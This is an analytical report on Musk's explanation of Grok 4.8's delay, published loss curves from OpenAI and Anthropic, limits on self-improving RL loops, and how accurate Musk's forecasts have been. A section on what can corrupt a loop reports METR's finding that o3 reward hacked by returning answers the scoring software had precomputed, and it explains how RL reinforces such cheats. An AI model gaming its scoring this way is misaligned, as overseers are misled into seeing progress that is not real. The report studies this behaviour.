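Twelve days after Musk's November 10 statements, OpenAI published internal measurements of the kind his remark lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss and proposes that developers use the measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

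METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, when the trend changed. It then fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 14% a year after it.

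A strong loop might look like this, but the pseudonymous gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the break could have a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, which would fit the five or six months between Spud and a later model, Astra 6.2. gw doesn't claim certainty but considers this the default explanation.

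In the table of gains, that would be the row without a loop, because people and chips supply the improvement from outside. The distinction is hard to draw from loss alone, since a research result lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or a model found it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, not from having more of it. That would suggest better methods, but it wouldn't show whether people or models discovered them. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

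The acceleration also doesn't appear on every measure. METR published a short note on December 5 about two capability indexes that show no acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer.

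Even a good loss record would be of little use for testing Musk's remark if he was talking about RL. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's, and pointed out that the measure does not depend on RL. GPT-4o and o3 would look almost the same on it. Losses for Grok 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 could show whether xAI's base models were improving faster, but they would not show a loop that began after pretraining.

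### What can stop or corrupt a loop

The loop first runs out of useful tasks, meaning ones that still teach the model something. In the example with 1,000 tasks, 58% were expected to be useful after one stage and 26% after two. To find 1,000 useful tasks, the model would have to attempt about 1,700 after one stage and about 3,800 after two. Harder tasks solve the problem only if somebody can keep making them and check the answers. If Grok's agents write their own tasks, they may tend to write ones they can already solve.

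The scoring can also reward the wrong thing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, METR, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a fast program, for instance, it found and returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed. On another set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the model could see how the first set was scored.

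RL can reinforce a cheat in the same way as a real solution. If the model tries a trick in 2% of its attempts, the trick appears at least once in about 15% of groups of eight attempts. When the trick earns full marks and the honest attempts fail, RL makes it more common, so it appears in more groups. Scores rise, perhaps faster and faster, while the model gets no better at the work. Grok 4.7's heavy length penalty, which IT之家 reported as a possible cause of that model's delay, shows that xAI's scoring has had faults even when nobody suspected the model of cheating.

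Errors in model-written data build up in a different way. Suppose each generation of examples repeats the errors of the last and adds new ones to 2% of the examples, and cleaning then removes a fixed share *c* of all errors. The error rate settles at

2% × (1 − *c*)/*c*

which is 0.5% if cleaning catches 80% of the errors, 2% if it catches half, and 8% if it catches a fifth. Without cleaning, the rate goes up by about two percentage points each generation. The formula assumes that cleaning is equally good at finding old and new errors. If the model that writes the examples also judges them, the errors it can't recognize will survive every round. Filters may miss subtler traits altogether, like the preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' experiment.

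Chips limit how fast this loop can run. As tasks get harder, attempts get longer, and if they take twice as many tokens, the same inference chips produce half as many attempts. A company can compensate for a while by moving chips from pretraining to RL. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, argues that a recent acceleration in the length of tasks AI can complete may have come from RL quickly catching up with pretraining in scale. If so, it was a one-time effect that moved the longer trend forward by less than a year. The post names Grok 4, the 2025 model, as one for which RL had almost caught up already. xAI would then have had less room than most companies to gain from moving chips to RL for Grok 4.8. It could still make its chips work more efficiently, which was the purpose of the new software.

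Finally, a loop may improve only the skills it trains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress and found that the acceleration began at about the time developers started relying more on RL and on models that reason before answering. One measure showed no acceleration. It was built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on those conditions. Grok 4.8 could similarly improve quickly at the tasks in its RL run and slowly at everything else, and Musk's statement that "scores are improving" would still be true if he was looking at tests of those tasks.

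### What xAI would have to publish

Benchmark results at release will show how good Grok 4.8 is, but one model's final scores can't show how training produced that performance, so each explanation of the "positive feedback loop" needs its own evidence.

| Explanation | What xAI would have to publish | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising scores | Named tests, with scores from several dated points in the RL run | Gains on tests that played no part in training |
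| More learning from each round | The share of tasks with both passes and failures, and the gain per unit of computing on a fixed test | Both increase while the tasks and the number of attempts stay the same |
| Users' work as data | Two otherwise identical models, one trained without the newest user records, and usage before and after each release | The model with the records does better, and better models attract more use |
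| Grok as a developer | The time and computing that similar projects needed with and without Grok, for several versions of Grok | Grok saves time, and each version saves more than the last |

The evidence on RL would be the easiest to provide. The training software has to compare the attempts at every task, so xAI probably already has a record of how many tasks had mixed results. It could publish that as a single curve without revealing the tasks. An increase would show that more tasks were teaching the model something. If the gain per unit of computing increased too, that would be good evidence of a loop. xAI would also have to disclose any change in the mix of tasks, because engineers can raise the same curve by removing tasks that are too easy or too hard.

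xAI could test how much users' records improve the model by fine-tuning two copies of a smaller model, one with the records and one without. This would cost much less than training Grok 4.8 twice. To test the whole loop, the company would also need to know how many users came because the model was better, rather than because of marketing or a lower price.

The claim that Grok speeds up its own development would take the most work to establish. xAI could randomly assign comparable engineering projects to teams with and without Grok, then compare how long the projects took, including time spent correcting Grok's work. If project times typically varied by 40% of the average, xAI would need about 63 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in time, and about 250 in each to detect a 10% reduction. It would then have to repeat the test with a newer Grok, because a time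 reduction that stayed the same between versions wouldn't be a feedback loop.

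## How did observers read the claims, and how reliable have Musk's forecasts been?

Few observers addressed Musk's explanation of the delay. Most who wrote about his November 10 posts highlighted his praise for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and no named reporter or researcher appears to have examined his claims about fine-tuning data or a feedback loop. His earlier forecasts are a better guide to how far to trust him. The wait for a new Grok has often been two or three times as long as he said, and he has been too optimistic about how the next model would compare with its rivals. He has been more accurate about models that already existed.

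### What people picked up in November

EconoTimes repeated Musk's account of the rewrite and the revised dataset without comment from anyone outside the company. IBTimes UK focused on the comparison with Opus 5.5 and added that even fierce rivals can recognize excellence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, a weekly survey of AI news, mentioned Musk's praise in passing while asking whether Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 was a better everyday model than Opus 5.5, "which as Elon Musk says is a masterpiece".

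A week later, the table of contents of Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) listed new models from Google and the Chinese developer Qwen, but not Grok 4.8. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind Astra and four behind Fable 5.2. Musk had no scores to compare with these and, according to Schock, said xAI was not optimizing for benchmarks.

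### Candor about a weaker model

Observers most often read Musk's remark as frank. Executives rarely call an upcoming product worse than a competitor's, and the remark fit what he had been saying all year.

In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). In July, he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said no other company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a Washington Examiner article, contrasts this with his September 2025 statement that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic".

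Musk was reportedly just as blunt in private. In his first address to Cursor's staff, in mid-August, he said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing, according to Pearl, which cites The Information's account based on five anonymous insiders. In September he told China Media Group that Grok 4.7 was a solid workhorse but not as good as Opus 5.5, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report on the interview, *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól*.

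Musk used to soften such praise more. LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* reports an earlier post in which he admired that model's pretraining but said that Grok was still better at logic and that Tesla's chip designers preferred it. In November he offered a future model, Grok 5, as consolation.

Musk has a commercial reason to be polite, since SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic. His July post came in an exchange about whether he could "kill" the company, and he added that he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly. But he could stay on good terms with Anthropic without calling its product better than his own, so the concession still seems sincere. It doesn't help much in judging his explanation of the delay, though, because he could be honest about how good Grok 4.8 is and still be wrong, or selective, about why it was late.

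### Ordinary trouble or an excuse?

Nobody outside xAI seems to have argued in detail that the delay was routine. Kevin Kaminski of Big Hat Group came closest, taking the reported beta tests as a sign that development was continuing. He advised companies to prepare their own evaluations but not to plan purchases around a model with no price or release date.

xAI's own history gives this reading some support. SpaceXAI also reworked its SFT examples for Grok 4.6, so revising them is evidently a normal part of its work. But that revision caused no known delay, so "we revised the data" can't by itself explain a slip of about seven weeks. Either the job was larger this time or something went wrong with it, and Musk didn't say which.

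The less charitable view is that Musk's explanation is an excuse for xAI falling behind. No named observer accused him of this in November, though Schock pointed out that Musk's dates for this model had already proved wrong once and that the coverage relied mostly on one website and Musk's own posts. Portfolio manager John Belton had expressed doubts about xAI's position in August, when Grok 4.6 had just matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. He told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic."

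By late October Grok had dropped out of the top six on that index, though the change in tests may have caused some of the fall.

Musk's explanations have also changed. In March he said xAI had been badly built. In September, according to PCWPlus, he said it was partly that his AI effort was about three years old and Anthropic's about six. In November he blamed software and data. These reasons fit together quite well, because a company that started late and built its systems in a hurry would probably have to rebuild them, though a skeptic could see a new reason for every disappointment. The explanations also cover different things. A software rewrite can explain why Grok 4.8 was late but not why Musk expected it to be worse than Opus 5.5, and he doesn't seem to have used it to explain that.

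### A sign of accelerating progress?

The phrase "positive feedback loop" is easy to read this way, but no published reaction seems to have done so. Mowshowitz discussed the subject, without connecting it to Grok, in the same issue that quoted Musk on Opus 5.5. He described a METR report on the acceleration of AI research as one of the week's three big stories. He saw a real chance of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a year, but he also thought many people had shortened their forecasts too much in response to the report.

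The best argument for the optimistic reading is that xAI uses methods similar to its rivals', so whatever is speeding up their work may be speeding up xAI's too. But a shared speedup wouldn't help xAI catch up, because its feedback loop would have to be stronger than Anthropic's to close the gap between them.

Some observers have credited Musk with a claim of acceleration that he probably didn't make. PCWPlus's headline described Grok as "developing 100% a month", but the figure in the article is for growth in Grok Bot's users, whose number Musk said was roughly doubling every month. The company published no user data to support this. Doubling every month for a year would multiply the number of users by 4,096, so the pace could only be temporary. At most, the claim supports one half of the loop in which users' work becomes training data, and it isn't evidence that the model was getting better.

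Commentators were more willing to announce a turning point in the summer. 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？* reported Musk's claims that Grok 4.5 was close to Opus and that a new model would follow every month, and asked whether the AI world was about to be upended. xAI kept to that pace only loosely, and only until September.

### Forecasts of dates

Musk has been promising Grok 5 for well over a year. In August 2025 he said it would be out before the end of the year, and in November he moved it to the first quarter of 2026. The table lists those dates alongside his forecasts for Grok 4.8, with elapsed time counted to December 6, 2026.

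| Forecast | Wait he forecast | Actual wait | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025: Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | About 5 months | About 16 months so far | Missed |
| November 2025: Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Up to 4½ months | Over 12 months so far | Missed |
| September 14, 2026: Grok 4.8 starts RL within the week | Up to 7 days | Up to 57 days | Missed |
| November 10: limited access to Grok 4.8 that week | Up to 5 days | 19 days at most | Probably met |
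| Mid-November: one to two more weeks of polishing | 7–14 days | About 3 weeks so far | Missed |

The models xAI did release fit the same pattern. Grok 4.5 took two to three times as long as Musk had promised in May, and Grok 4.7 took almost twice as long as the ten days he had forecast. Grok 4.6 came out in the week he had named, but he named it only eight days before the launch, when the work was presumably almost finished.

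Musk's forecasts can be wrong even when he makes them shortly before the event. He predicted the start of Grok 4.8's RL less than a week ahead and missed by far more, in proportion to the lead time, than he did with any release. It is much harder for a company to know that a training stage will go well on software nobody has used at that scale than to know that a finished model will go on sale next week.

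On November 10, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, so by January 10 or February 10, 2027. If it takes two to three times as long, as with Grok 4.5, it will happen between March and August. This is a rough correction based on a handful of cases, and even August could be too early, judging by his two earlier Grok 5 forecasts. It also assumes that Grok 5 will eventually be good enough to pass Opus 5.5.

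### Forecasts of quality

| Claim or forecast | When he made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic was never going to win | September 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 is an "Opus-class model" | July 8, 2026 | Partly met |
| Grok 4.7 will exceed all current models | August | Missed |
| Grok 4.7 will beat Grok 4.6 in every respect | By early September | Mostly met |
| Grok 4.7 is roughly level with Opus 5.0 | September 14 | Unclear |
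| Grok 4.8 will be a clear improvement | September 14 | Open |
| Grok 4.9 may match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable | September 14 | Open |
| Grok 5 may surpass everything current and will be the model that reaches AGI | September 14 | Open |
| Grok will catch up with the leaders in 2027 | Late September | Open |
| Grok 4.8 is "not as good" as Opus 5.5 | November 10 | Open |
| Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months | November 10 | Open until February 10, 2027 |

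Musk's launch post, quoted by Axios, called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", which was reasonable if he meant an Opus model that was no longer the newest. In BoumTAC's Hacker News thread *Grok 4.5*, the commenter Tiberium put the model at about the level of Opus 4.7, judging by its benchmarks, and noted that Musk had said the same. The newsletter ctrlaltread objected that xAI's own chart was less flattering, with Grok 4.5 narrowly beating Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trailing it on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. Addy Osmani, a software developer who tried the model, called it a strong all-rounder that competed on speed and value, and thought another user's description of it as "not the best at anything" was fair.

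Musk made a much more ambitious forecast for Grok 4.7. In one version, reported in The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, he said it would surpass every existing model. He was replying to a post by the AI startup Cognition, which had ranked Grok 4.6 above GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. He acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release something better, but thought xAI's training data was strong and unique.

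In SpaceXAI's launch table, Grok 4.7 led on two of seven tests. It scored 64.0% in electrical engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 56.4%, and 19.6% on legal work, where Fable 5.1 scored 6.7%. On DeepSWE it was one point ahead of Fable 5.1 but behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 led on the other four. Grok 4.7 was competitive, but the forecast was clearly wrong.

In late September Musk told China Media Group that xAI had so far used only a small amount of Tesla's and SpaceX's engineering data, according to PCWPlus. That may partly explain the result, since much of the data he was counting on for an advantage would not yet have gone into the model. He still expects that data to make Grok unusually good at physical engineering, and the electrical engineering score is at least consistent with that.

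Musk's forecasts were more accurate when he compared new Grok models with earlier ones. Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests. He was wrong about its token use, and he expected it to be slightly slower to serve, but xAI served it just as fast. It is fairly easy to forecast that a larger model with more training will beat its predecessor. To forecast its rank, Musk also has to guess what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will release in the meantime.

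Musk's open forecasts about Grok's rank will be hard to score for the same reason. When he said Grok 4.9 might match Astra or Fable, the current Fable was version 5.1. Two months later, Anthropic had released 5.2 and OpenAI had moved to GPT-6.2 Astra. If Grok 4.9 equals the September models, it would meet the forecast as he made it but could still be well behind the newer ones. The word "might" also makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. The AGI forecast is even harder to score because IT之家's account of his reply gives no date or definition, so people who define general intelligence differently will disagree about whether Grok 5 has it.

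His November forecast is much easier to check because it specifies a rival model and a period. By February, though, Opus 5.5 will be more than four months old, and Mowshowitz judges that Fable 5.2 already outperforms it on the hardest tasks. So Grok 5 could beat Opus 5.5 on schedule without taking the lead. In August, Musk expected Grok 4.7 to take first place within weeks, but by late September he was hoping to catch up in 2027.
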